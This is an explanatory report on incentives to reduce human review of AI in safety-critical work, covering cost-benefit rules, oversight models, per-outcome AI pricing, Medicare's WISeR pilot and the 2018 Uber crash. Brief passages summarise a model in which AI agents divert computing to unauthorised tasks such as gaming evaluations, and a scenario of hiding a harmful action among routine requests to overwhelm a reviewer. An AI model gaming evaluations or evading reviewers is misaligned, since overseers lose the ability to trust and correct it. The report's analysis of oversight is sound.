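# Commercial pressure to cut human review of AI, and when safety-critical work can be automated without it

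## Human review and the two tasks compared

Human review of AI means that a qualified person checks an AI output before anyone uses it and can reject it. Regulators, AI developers and their customers commonly recommend it where a mistake could injure someone. Review takes time and usually requires someone skilled enough to have done the work unaided, so firms that sell or use AI tools have reasons to want less of it. The harm from reducing it depends heavily on the task.

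An engineering office at a power plant might have two AI tools. One searches the plant's records. An engineer planning a pump repair types a question, and the tool returns passages from maintenance procedures, old design calculations and reports of earlier faults. The other sizes components. An engineer describes a beam or cable and the load it must carry, and the tool returns a size.

### What happens if nobody checks

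Most of the search tool's mistakes do little harm. The engineer has to read the results to use them, so an irrelevant passage wastes only a minute. An out-of-date procedure is worse, since it looks much like the current one. The most troublesome mistake is a missing passage. Suppose an old report records a crack in the bracket that holds the pump, and the tool does not return that report. The engineer sees five useful results and no sign that a sixth is missing. This kind of error is called a silent omission, because something needed is missing and nothing in the output shows it.

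The sizing tool's mistakes lead more directly to physical harm. A beam that is too large wastes steel, but one that is too small may sag, crack or collapse, possibly years later under a rare load. For a beam supported at each end, with an even load *w* per metre over a span *L*, the greatest bending moment is *wL*²/8, and the beam must be strong enough to resist it. A load of 20 kilonewtons per metre (about two tonnes) over 6 metres gives 90 kilonewton-metres. If the tool takes the span as 5 metres, it gets 62.5 and chooses a beam for that moment. The rest of the calculation is correct, but the real beam has to resist 44% more bending than the calculation shows. The margins in design codes might absorb an error of that size, but they also have to cover other uncertainties.

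### The tools in practice

Both tools have real counterparts. Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, has installed Neutron Enterprise, a search system from the company Atomic Canyon. Its retrieval models were trained on more than 53 million pages of US nuclear regulatory data, and the system connects to a plant's own licensing documents, procedures, maintenance history and engineering records, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. Maureen Zawalick, an executive at Diablo Canyon, estimated that staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching, The Markup (2025) reported.

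Zawalick called the system a "copilot" and not a "decision-maker", and Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, described its aim as simple and low-stakes. But the plan already included a later version that would summarise the plant's instructions and reports, and executives from both companies told Utility Dive that the system could eventually play a more direct role in building and operating plants. A judgement that the search tool is safe to use unchecked would not automatically apply to those later uses.

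Automatic sizing is further from routine use, but researchers have built working systems. One, described by Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework...*, splits the job between a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and conventional engineering software. The language model turns a written request into dimensions, materials and loads. A finite-element solver then calculates stresses and movements by dividing the structure into small pieces and computing how each one behaves. A code checker compares the results with fixed limits, such as a maximum sag of 1/250 of the span, or 24 millimetres for a 6-metre beam.

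If the design fails, the language model receives a list of the violations, the size of each, and the direction in which to change the design. It then tries again. After ten failed rounds, the system issues a warning and leaves the decision to the user. In 44 test cases, compliance with the design codes rose from 56.8% without this loop to 98.6% with it.

Vendors are also automating the steps around the calculation. In a demonstration by the engineering-software company VIKTOR (2026), staff raised the loads on a structure and asked an AI agent to rerun the whole job. The agent fetched the new forces, resized the foundations and redesigned their reinforcement without anyone re-entering numbers by hand. This saves time and removes a source of typing errors, but it also gives engineers one less chance to notice a load that looks wrong.

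### Safety-critical work, automation and oversight

Safety-critical work is work in which an error can lead to death, serious injury or major environmental damage. The nearest equivalent in US nuclear regulation is a set of quality-assurance rules, which CustomsMobile's *Appendix B to Part 50* reproduces as they stood in August 2026. They apply to all activities that affect the safety functions of equipment meant to prevent accidents or limit their consequences, including design, purchasing, maintenance and repair. Under that approach, whether a task is safety-critical depends on the task rather than the software used for it. Searching for the repair history of a reactor coolant pump can be safety-critical, while searching for last year's catering contract with the same tool is not.

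The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard *Automation* (2003) defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a person used to perform. Both tools fit that definition even if an engineer checks everything they produce. Unreviewed automation is a narrower category in which people use the AI output without checking each case, though other checks may exist.

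Oversight, the broadest term, covers every arrangement by which people check, monitor, limit or stop an AI system. Human review is one kind. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. They also expect several people to share the job. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient, a system designer watches for declining accuracy across many patients, and a compliance officer can order the system to be retrained.

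People in the field often describe these arrangements by where the human stands in relation to a "loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, instead ask whether the output would still take effect if the person did nothing.

Baum and Laux compare the human in the loop to a gate. In the engineering office, no beam size reaches a drawing until an engineer has approved it. Human review requires this gate, but the gate alone is not enough, because an engineer who approves every size without looking has reviewed nothing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) likewise warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it.

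With a human on the loop, the output takes effect unless the person steps in. Baum and Laux compare this to a switch. For example, beam sizes pass into the drawings while an engineer monitors them and can stop any that look wrong. The engineer needs a chance to act before a size takes effect, and a delay can provide one. If the office holds each day's sizes until five o'clock and then releases whatever nobody has stopped, the engineer can still stop a bad size at four.

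Checking only a sample costs even less. An engineer who checks one size in twenty, chosen at random, will on average catch at most 5% of the errors directly, even with perfect judgement. In general, the detection rate (the share of AI errors that a check catches) is the fraction sampled multiplied by the reviewer's detection rate on those cases. Sampling is more useful for measuring how often the tool is wrong. Several wrong sizes in one week's sample would be a good reason to stop using it. However, a check made after the sizes are in use mainly improves later outputs. Baum and Laux class this kind of periodic review as a delayed form of being on the loop, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) examines an example from less critical work.

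Finally, someone can be held accountable afterwards. Under Appendix B, a nuclear licensee may delegate quality-assurance work to contractors but remains responsible for it. When accountability works, it does so by giving people a reason to take care beforehand, not by catching particular errors.

Baum and Laux use "oversight" more narrowly, only when a person is prepared and able to intervene from outside the process. By their definition, an engineer whose approval the process needs is a participant in it. One person can hold both roles, but they warn that combining them creates conflicts of interest and a risk of automation bias. The broader usage is closer to everyday speech, and the warning applies under either definition.

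In the interviews reported in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly everyone described a human in the loop, who approves the AI's work, as the current default. Many expected a shift to a human on the loop, who monitors it. One interviewee strongly supported keeping humans in the loop in the energy industry, but added that as confidence grows, "we can see how we can incrementally release the human". The interviewee did not say how much confidence would be enough or what evidence should produce it.

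### Stages and levels of automation

"Releasing the human" can mean different things, because a tool may automate only part of a job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Each stage can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The paper's ten-point scale for decisions runs from level 1, where the computer offers no help, to level 10, where it acts alone and ignores the human. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out.

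Baum and Laux argue that the move from level 5 to level 6, though only one of nine steps on the scale, is a change of kind, because the human no longer has to approve the job and can only stop it. Required human review also ends at this step. If the engineer is away from the desk, the job waits at level 5 but proceeds at level 6.

The two tools sit in different places on the model.

| Stage | Search tool | Sizing tool |
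|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: it selects which passages the engineer sees | Varies: an engineer may enter the loads, or the tool may fetch them from other software |
| Analysing it | Low for plain search, higher once it writes summaries | High: it computes stresses and movements |
| Deciding | None: the engineer decides what to do about the pump | High: it picks the size, at level 5 if an engineer must approve it and level 6 or above if not |
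| Acting | None | Partial: it may produce drawings and reports, but people still make and install the beam |

As the table shows, the search tool is the safer of the two in one respect, because a person always stands between its output and any physical act. But that person relies on what the tool returns, so low automation at the deciding stage gives limited protection against an omission at the gathering stage. An engineer who never sees the crack report, for example, may reasonably decide to reuse a cracked bracket.

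Parasuraman and colleagues meant their model to guide design. They proposed judging each choice of stage and level first by its effects on human performance, and then by how reliable the automation is and how harmful its consequences could be. Other researchers doubt that such models predict human performance well. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agreed with him that the models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. This objection is serious for anyone who wants to predict reviewers' behaviour from a position on the scale, but less so for anyone who uses the model only to state exactly which part of a job a tool has taken over.

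### Checks that remain without a reviewer

Other checks can remain when human review is removed. The solver and code checker in Luo and colleagues' system form a deterministic check, a fixed computation that always gives the same result for the same output. Engineers can also load-test a beam or cable before relying on it. Later stages of design and construction catch some errors too, for instance when a fabricator notices that one beam is much lighter than its neighbours.

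Nuclear regulation has long allowed designs to be verified in ways other than reading through them. Appendix B accepts design reviews, alternative or simplified calculations, or a suitable test programme. A test programme used in place of the other methods must include testing a prototype under the most adverse design conditions. Whichever method a plant uses, people other than the original designers must carry out the check, although they may work for the same organisation. Appendix B may become partly optional, because in July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed letting licensees choose a different, internationally aligned quality-assurance framework (NRC, 2026).

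A remaining check is worth most if it is independent, meaning that its assumptions, data and method do not come from the thing it is checking. In the example of the beam with the wrong span, a solver that receives a span of 5 metres from the language model will correctly confirm that the beam is strong enough for 5 metres. The solver's method is independent, but it still relies on the language model's data. Luo and colleagues anticipated this problem, so their system shows the user the structure type, dimensions, supports and loads, and waits for confirmation before running the solver. Even a design loop that repairs its own violations therefore still has a person check the inputs, where a wrong number could enter unnoticed.

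The search tool has fewer such checks. Software can confirm that a quoted passage appears in the records and comes from the current revision, but no formula can confirm that the tool has found every relevant record, because that depends on what is relevant to the repair. The sizing tool is therefore easier to check by machine, even though its errors are more dangerous.

Whether markets remove human review that ought to stay is a separate question from which safety-critical tasks can do without it. The first depends on who saves money when a check is removed and who suffers when an error gets through. The second depends on what the errors look like and what else would catch them. A firm may be right that a task doesn't need review even if it dropped the review only to save money, and acting in good faith doesn't guarantee that it is right.

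## When review is worth its cost, and to whom

### The cost rule

Human review costs something on every case and prevents harm on only a few. Let *p* be the chance that an AI output contains an error, *d* the detection rate, *H* the harm an uncaught error does and *c* the cost of one review. Review then prevents *p* × *d* × *H* of harm per case on average, and it is worth doing when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*.

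In an example with invented numbers, the sizing tool gets one size in 500 dangerously wrong, so *p* is 0.002. An engineer who checks its work catches 60% of those errors, and each one that reaches a building costs $500,000 on average in injuries, repairs and lost use. Without review, the expected harm is $1,000 per size. Review removes $600 of that and leaves $400. If the engineer's time costs $150 per size, review is worth paying for.

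Real inputs are rarely this precise, but the rule also shows how far they can change before review is no longer worth its cost. With the other numbers fixed, that happens if the tool gets fewer than one in 2,000 sizes wrong, or if the engineer catches fewer than 15% of its errors.

The engineer's time is only part of *c*, which also includes the cost of correct outputs that reviewers reject and the cost of delay. Suppose the engineer wrongly rejects 5% of correct sizes and each rejection causes $2,000 of rework. That adds about $100 per case. If the delay costs another $100, the full cost is $350. Review is still worthwhile, but its net gain falls from $450 to $250.

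A worker who finds an error must still redo the task, which takes effort and may fail. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes this step in a formal version of the rule. In this report's notation, the net gain from review becomes *p* × *d* × (*r* × *H* − *k*) − *c*, where *r* is the chance that the redone work is right and *k* is the cost of redoing it. With *r* at 0.9 and *k* at $1,000, the benefit of review drops from $600 to $539. In the paper's model, the worker also chooses how hard to check. Each increase in effort catches fewer additional errors and adds more cost than the last, so the best level of checking usually lets some errors through.

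Reading the search tool's results rarely reveals a silent omission. If it detects 2% of omissions, and *p* and *H* are the same as before, it prevents only $20 of the $1,000 in expected harm per search. That form of review fails the test, but the $1,000 of expected harm could still justify paying for a second search by a different method.

### The share of harm borne

So far the rule has counted harm to everyone, but a firm deciding whether to review has a reason to count only the share it bears itself. If that share is 10%, review has a benefit of $60 to the firm and a cost of $150, so the firm drops the check. This leaves the firm $90 better off per case, but everyone taken together $450 worse off. The firm would need to bear at least 25% of the harm for review to pay for itself.

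Bearing only a low share of the harm from errors can also leave a firm with reviewers who are less able to catch them. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) simulates an organisation that relies on an automated checker and must decide how much human checking skill to maintain for when it fails. An organisation that bore all the harm caught 50% of errors when the checker first failed, while one that bore 30% caught only 23%. Below a share of about 6%, or about 3% if failures tended to last, the organisation invested nothing in skill. The exact figures depend on assumed costs, but the simulation gives a good reason not to judge review by the number of reviewers. Two firms could each have an engineer sign every design when only one has paid to keep its engineer in practice.

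### Do markets supply too little review?

The argument that they do has four premises:

1. The cost of review grows with the amount of AI output.
2. A firm that drops review keeps the money it saves.
3. Part of the harm falls on other people, or comes late, or is rare enough to overlook.
4. Competitors that skip review can undercut those that keep it.

If all four are true, firms will drop reviews that benefit society more than they cost, and a firm that keeps reviewing will lose business.

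Human review remains expensive when AI writes faster, because people don't read any faster. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that meaningful oversight takes the same time and expertise that AI was meant to free up. Agencies can therefore get the promised savings only to the extent that they relax oversight.

Better AI may not solve this. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. Inspectors are also more likely to miss targets that are rare, so as errors become rarer, each one can cost more to find. Keeping reviewers attentive may also require higher pay, according to research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described in the Wharton AI & Analytics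 Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

The premise is much weaker for deterministic checks. Running a code checker on another thousand beam designs costs almost nothing.

Whether the firm keeps the saving depends on its contracts and on how soon competition forces prices down. Inside the firm, some of the saving may go to the employee who skips the check. Huang and colleagues model this case. In their main numerical example, a success is worth 14 units more than a failure to the worker and 26 more to the institution. The worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Handing the task to the AI unchecked therefore lowers the worker's expected value by 1.4 units but saves effort worth up to 5. The institution loses 2.6 units and gets back at most 1.5. Many workers who are poor at checking would rationally hand the task over, and the institution would be worse off whenever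 they did.

In the basic model, a worker does best by delegating everything or nothing. A slight improvement in the AI can therefore lower the quality of the work, by moving a worker who is weak at checking from doing every task by hand to delegating every task without checking. In an extension where delegation carries a steadily increasing penalty, this shift is gradual, but quality still falls. Rewarding visible checking reduces the problem in the model.

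Huang and colleagues also fitted the model to data from one clinician reading chest X-rays. The clinician got 17 of 38 cases fully right alone, and 15 with the AI's help in about a third less time. The two-case difference could easily be chance, and the researchers present the exercise as an illustration, not a test.

The premise about harm to others has the most support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that nobody can make a firm pay for a harm that can't be connected to it. To trace the failure of a beam after twenty years, someone would need a record of which tool chose the size, what load the tool used and who approved the result.

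Delay alone can make review cost a firm more than it is worth to the firm, even if the firm will eventually pay for all the harm. If a firm expects to pay the full $500,000 in twenty years and discounts future money at 8% a year, it values that payment at about $107,000 today. Review is then worth $129 to the firm, less than its $150 cost.

The rarity of errors has a similar effect on judgement. If the tool makes an average of one error in 500 sizes, an office that has used it for 100 sizes has an 82% chance of having had no errors. Its staff may honestly conclude that checking is a waste of time.

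However, firms bear very different shares of the harm. The owner of a nuclear plant could lose the plant in an accident, while the company that sold the owner a design tool might lose one customer. The argument is therefore stronger for vendors and contractors than for firms that own and operate what they design.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk may lose ground to faster rivals. But for a firm to undercut its rivals by skipping review, customers must also be unable to tell which firms review their work, or the harm must fall on someone else, such as the people who later use the building. A customer who would suffer the $600 of harm, and who could see which firms reviewed their work, would pay $150 more for the review. Regulation can also prevent undercutting. US quality-assurance rules require verification of every nuclear safety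 design, so a supplier can't openly offer a cheaper design without it.

Even if firms check too little, making them all spend more might not help. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an economy in which AI agents divert some of their firms' computing capacity to unauthorised tasks, such as gaming an evaluation, which raises the risk of a loss that hits everyone. When all firms spend more on verification, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, so the agents have less reason to do useful work. That partly cancels the benefit, so human welfare doesn't necessarily improve. It can improve if firms pay for the verification by buying slightly less AI capacity. The model is about agents pursuing their own goals, so it applies only loosely to ordinary mistakes in a beam calculation, but it is still a reason not to assume that more checking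 is always better.

The argument for human review is persuasive when firms bear little of the harm from errors and their customers can't see whether they review. It is much less persuasive when the operator would suffer most of the loss, or when a cheap automatic check would catch the same errors.

### The model of Catalini, Hui and Wu

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends the argument to a whole economy. It ranks tasks from 0 (easiest to automate) to 1 (hardest). Automating task *i* costs *i*/*K*, where *K* is computing power and accumulated knowledge, so automation gets cheaper as *K* grows.

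The cost of verifying a task is *w* × *t*/*S*, where *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is the time before the outcome reveals whether the work was right, and *S* is the expert's experience. Firms automate a task when doing so costs less than the wage. They can afford to verify it when verification costs less than a budget, *B*. These two tests divide tasks into four zones.

| | Verification is affordable | Verification is too expensive |
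|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: AI does the work and people check it | Runaway risk zone: AI does the work and checking costs more than the budget |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone: people do the work and others can check it | Pure tacit zone: people do the work and others can't affordably check it |

Suppose that automation is cheap for 40% of tasks and verification is affordable for 50%. People might then be able to check everything that AI does. If *K* doubles, automation becomes cheap for 80% of tasks. Unless verification improves, at least 30% of all tasks are then in the runaway risk zone, where tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

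Firms may still automate those tasks. They save the wage, and if verification costs more than the share of a failure's cost they expect to pay themselves, it is rational for them to use the output unverified. The firm that bore 10% of the harm in the earlier example made the same choice.

Catalini and colleagues give another reason why firms check too little. A firm pays for all of its own checking, but other firms can use the tools and safety knowledge that the checking produces. In their model, each firm adds checks until the next one costs as much as the firm's share of the harm it prevents. A firm whose share is below 100% therefore checks less than society would want.

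Given these formulas, Catalini and colleagues prove that the fraction of tasks worth automating approaches 100% as *K* grows, while human experience limits how much people can affordably verify. The formulas are assumptions, and the model takes the wage, the verification budget and the growth in computing power as given. It also assumes that automation removes the practice through which people gain experience, and that AI systems checking other AI systems tend to miss the same errors. Both assumptions are plausible, but they don't estimate the size of either effect, and they only sketch their extensions on liability and excessive deployment. Their model explains how a gap between automation and verification could open, but it provides no evidence of how large the gap is or how fast it is growing.

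The formula's treatment of time also fits work with no reliable early test, such as corporate strategy, better than work that can be checked early. A beam's weakness may stay hidden for decades, so the formula, read literally, would make beams extremely expensive to verify, yet an engineer can recalculate the bending moment in a few minutes. Catalini and colleagues recognise such cases and call them "easy verification".

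### The case for less review

Delaying a correct output can injure people too. Suppose engineers find the cracked pump bracket, and the sizing tool designs a stronger replacement. The cracked bracket carries the load until it is replaced. If each day of waiting causes $400 of expected harm, a two-day queue for review causes $800 of expected harm to prevent $600.

The people harmed by delay are also harder to identify, because investigators are more likely to trace an accident to a faulty bracket than to a delay in review. A manager who would be blamed for a bad approval but not for a slow one has a reason to review too much. How much of the harm decision-makers bear can lead them to review too much or too little.

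Reviewers can also add errors. The tool in the example gets 20 of 10,000 sizes wrong, and the engineer catches 12. Suppose the engineer also changes 1% of the correct sizes, and one in ten of those changes makes the size dangerous. That creates about 10 new errors, so review reduces the total by only about 2. If the engineer changed 2%, review would add about 20 errors and make the designs less safe.

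Adding review can make the existing review less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who tires as an automated guard passes along more cases. Safety rises at first and then falls. For instance, a rested reviewer who catches 60% of the errors in 20 cases catches more errors than an exhausted one who catches 10% of the errors in 80 similar cases. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one harmful action among many routine requests. Turan assumed the effect of fatigue instead of measuring it, and presents the result as a reason to run a study with real people.

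*Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems* (Zanardelli, 2025) disputes the common belief that adding a person to an automated process is always the low-risk choice. Its simulations compared a person, a machine and a combination of the two on easy, medium and hard tasks. On hard tasks in the main experiment, the combination produced the most value when working together improved performance. Without that improvement, the combination did worse than either alone and lost money on average.

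Much of the bad result comes from how Zanardelli set up the simulation. When working together brought no improvement, the pair performed at the average of the person and the machine but carried the costs of both, so it usually earned a lower margin than either alone. A reviewer who rejects an undersized beam isn't averaging two answers, so the simulation provides little evidence about how often review fails. It does support the simpler point that paying a second party is wasteful unless that party catches errors the first one makes.

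Finally, AI may become good enough that review stops being worthwhile. If the sizing tool's error rate fell to one in 2,500, review would prevent $120 of harm per size and still cost $150. An office producing 10,000 sizes a year would spend $1.5 million to prevent $1.2 million of harm. The same money might save more lives if spent on load tests or inspections of old structures.

This argument is serious, and anyone who accepts the cost rule has to accept that it will sometimes justify dropping review. It is strongest for routine outputs where errors do little harm and speed matters, and weakest for a design that can wait a day without hurting anyone. It also doesn't make the firm's own calculation reliable, because a firm bearing 10% of the harm would drop the review whether it prevented $600 of harm or $120.

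### Rare catastrophes

If an error has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a reviewer would catch it 60% of the time, review prevents $600 of expected harm, the same as for the beam. The cost rule treats the two cases alike, but there are good reasons to treat them differently.

Nobody can estimate a one-in-ten-million chance from ordinary experience. If the true chance is ten times higher, the benefit of review is $6,000, and years of successful use might not reveal the mistake. Losses from many small failures also average out over time, while a single catastrophe can destroy a firm or a town. A firm with $1 billion of assets can't pay for $10 billion of harm, so it bears at most 10% of the loss. The people living nearby may never have agreed to the risk or received any of the savings.

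For these reasons, safety engineers often set a limit on tolerable risk first, then weigh costs only among the options that meet it. The limit applies to *p* × (1 − *d*), the chance that an error occurs and gets past the check. In the beam example this is 0.0008, or 80 dangerous sizes in every 100,000. If the limit were one in 100,000, review would save more than it cost but leave the risk at 80 times the limit. To meet the limit, the engineer would have to catch 99.5% of errors, or the office would need a better tool or another independent check.

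In Gan and Gan's simulation, an organisation using the best automated checker caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked, but only 21.5% when it first failed, because the organisation had little reason to maintain human skill. This was the cheapest policy overall, even though the organisation bore all the harm, because failures were uncommon. Requiring it to be able to catch at least 50% of errors during any failure raised its costs by about 15%.

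Whether that cost is worth paying depends on how much harm an error could do while the checker is failing. A minimum standard can be set without knowing how often the checker will fail, but one that is too strict wastes money that could prevent harm elsewhere. Making a firm pay for all the harm it causes would correct its incentive to skip worthwhile reviews. It wouldn't by itself make the firm meet a limit on catastrophic risk, because the cheapest policy can exceed that limit even when the firm counts every expected loss.

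## How pricing, contracts and liability affect review

The cost rule takes as given how much a firm saves by skipping a check and how much of the resulting harm it bears. In practice, prices, contracts and courts determine both.

### Payment per resolved case

Intercom, a software company, sells an AI agent called Fin that answers questions from its clients' customers. In August 2026 Intercom charged clients $0.99 for each "outcome" and nothing when Fin simply passed a conversation to the client's staff.

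The main kind of outcome is a resolution, which Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* divides into confirmed and assumed. A customer confirms a resolution by replying with something like "that helped". Intercom assumes one if the customer leaves after Fin's answer without asking for more help. Intercom charges the client the same for both, and at most once per conversation.

Suppose Fin resolves 6,000 of a client's 10,000 conversations in a month. Intercom earns $5,940. If a more cautious version of Fin passed 500 of those 6,000 to staff, Intercom would earn $495 less.

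Intercom had reasonable grounds for choosing this model. Its head of pricing, Aisling O'Reilly, told Stripe, which supplies its billing software, that early users hesitated to pay for something that might not work. Charging for each employee who used the software would also have cut Intercom's revenue as Fin improved, since a client with 1,000 service staff might eventually need only 200. But O'Reilly added that "the entire company is now focused on driving resolution rates", which a company can raise either by improving the answers or by making a human harder to reach.

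Assumed resolutions are the weak point of this pricing. If a customer gives up in frustration after an answer, Intercom charges for a resolution unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation over. Sher also describes a setting that has Fin collect more information from customers who ask for a person. Intercom still charges if the customer then stops replying.

Several terms limit the incentive. Intercom removes the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. Clients can inspect every conversation they paid for, cap their spending, and write rules for when Fin must hand over. Intercom earns nothing from an unplanned handover, but it earns the full $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the client designed to end with a person. For example, a client could have Fin gather the details of a large refund and pass the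 case to an employee for a decision.

The terms are evidence of an incentive, but they don't show that the answers are worse, and ordinary customer service is not safety-critical. The same pricing would be more worrying for the sizing tool. Suppose its vendor earned $20 for each size that an engineer accepted unchanged. Luo and colleagues' system warns the user when ten attempts have failed, and each warning would then lose the vendor $20. Refunds would also be a weaker restraint, because a customer with an unsolved problem can come back the next day, while an undersized beam can go unnoticed for decades.

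### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, began a larger experiment with payment by result on 1 January 2026, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. It covers six states: Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, hired a private technology company in each state to decide whether certain treatments qualify for payment. CMS's *WISeR Model Participant Guide* sets out the procedure.

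1. A doctor asks for approval before providing one of the listed services, such as a steroid injection for back pain. A doctor who doesn't ask can treat the patient first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.
2. The company checks the request against Medicare's existing coverage rules, using AI and its own clinicians. It should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.
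3. If the request meets the rules, the company approves it. Before refusing a request on medical grounds, it must have a clinician review the case and confirm the refusal.
4. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician. The doctor can also provide the treatment anyway, let Medicare deny the claim, and appeal.

The company earns money only from refusals that stand. Its payment for each one is

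*B* × (1 − *D*) × 25% × *Q*.

Here *B* is what Medicare typically spends when a patient in that area receives the service. *D* is the share of such claims that Medicare already denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. Including it keeps companies from being paid for savings Medicare was already making. *Q* is 100% for companies that earn at least 85% of the available quality points, 95% for those that earn 60% to 84%, and 90% for the rest.

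For a service with a *B* of $10,000 and a *D* of 10%, a company earns $2,250 per refusal if it has a good score and $2,025 if it has the worst possible score. It earns nothing for an approval.

CMS argues that this doesn't reward wrongful refusals. A company receives only one payment per patient for a given service, however many times the doctor resubmits, and it pays for processing every resubmission. It also loses the payment if a resubmission or appeal succeeds. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* adds that the agency will audit decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company that performs badly. According to DLA Piper (2026), CMS therefore believes the companies' incentive is to get each decision right the first time.

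CMS also had a reason to want more checking. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, which doctors use on severe or chronic wounds, rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026). Most of that increase came from higher prices, though, which CMS addressed separately by setting a much lower national rate.

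Critics object, with some justification, that the companies' income still rises with the number of refusals. If a company wrongly refuses the $10,000 service and the decision has a 50% chance of being reversed, it still earns an average of $1,125 from the refusal, less the cost of handling any resubmissions. Taking the payment back after an appeal removes the gain from a wrongful refusal but doesn't impose a further loss. The quality score reduces pay by at most 10%. Deterrence therefore depends mostly on audits and the threat of losing the contract.

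Appeals in private Medicare plans, which have long required advance approval, suggest that wrongful refusals are a risk. Representative DelBene's office (2026) cites a 2018 federal report in which 75% of appealed refusals were overturned. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so the share of all refusals that were wrong was probably lower. But a company would keep its payment for any wrongful refusal that nobody appealed.

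A clinician must confirm any refusal before it takes effect. Requiring review of refusals is sensible because a wrongful refusal can leave a patient in pain, while a wrongful approval mainly costs Medicare money. But the clinicians work for the company that profits when they confirm a refusal. To judge whether their review is more than a formality, outsiders would need to know how often they overrule the AI and how long they spend on each case.

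#### The first year

EFF, a digital-rights group, sued CMS and obtained records that describe a difficult start. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. A high refusal rate doesn't show that the refusals were wrong. CMS chose these services because it suspected waste, and companies may also refuse requests with missing documents.

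Innovaccer, the company in Ohio, by contrast, told CMS about a month before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request automatically until it was. These approvals were unreviewed, but they were safer for patients than automatic denials, and Medicare bore the cost.

CMS soon pressed the companies to improve. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six between January and March. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. CMS also told Virtix that its pattern of denials raised questions about whether it was following the rules. The New Jersey company accepted responsibility for its backlog, and the Arizona company said its problems were technical and hadn't affected clinical reviews. Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that anyone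 lost necessary care.

In feedback that EFF published, some doctors described patients crying in pain while they waited for approval. Senator Cantwell's office said standard approvals at the University of Washington's hospitals took 15 to 20 days, up from three. These are direct reports of the harm that delay can do, but they don't measure how common such cases were, because doctors who were angry about the programme had more reason to send feedback, and the senator opposes it.

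The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* provides the best evidence on the programme's overall effect, by comparing the six states with the rest of the country. Over the first six months, steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% relative to the other states, and other targeted services fell by about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, which suggests that the programme caused the decline. The effect on injections shrank from 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second.

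Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said it couldn't show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. That distinction is crucial for patients, because a 15% drop in injections would be a success if all the missing ones were useless but a serious failure if most were needed.

The pilot's future is uncertain. The Senate narrowly declined in July to take up a repeal, but a House committee had already approved a ban on funding the pilot. The temporary spending law that keeps it running expires on 11 December 2026.

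### Uber's second operator

In the cases so far, the vendor has a financial reason to limit human involvement or to confirm the machine's refusals. Uber went further and removed a person. In 2018 the company was testing self-driving cars on public roads in Tempe, Arizona. An operator in the driver's seat served as a human on the loop, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

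Uber originally required two operators in each self-driving car and encouraged them to report colleagues who broke safety rules. It switched to one operator in October 2017, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road. The operator had been in charge of the car for about 19 minutes, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Police concluded that the operator had probably been streaming a television show on a phone.

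The safety magazine ISHN lists the NTSB's main findings. The driving system tracked Herzberg until the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid her or at least reduce the impact. Uber's managers could review how operators had behaved but rarely did. The NTSB found that removing the second operator made this ineffective oversight worse.

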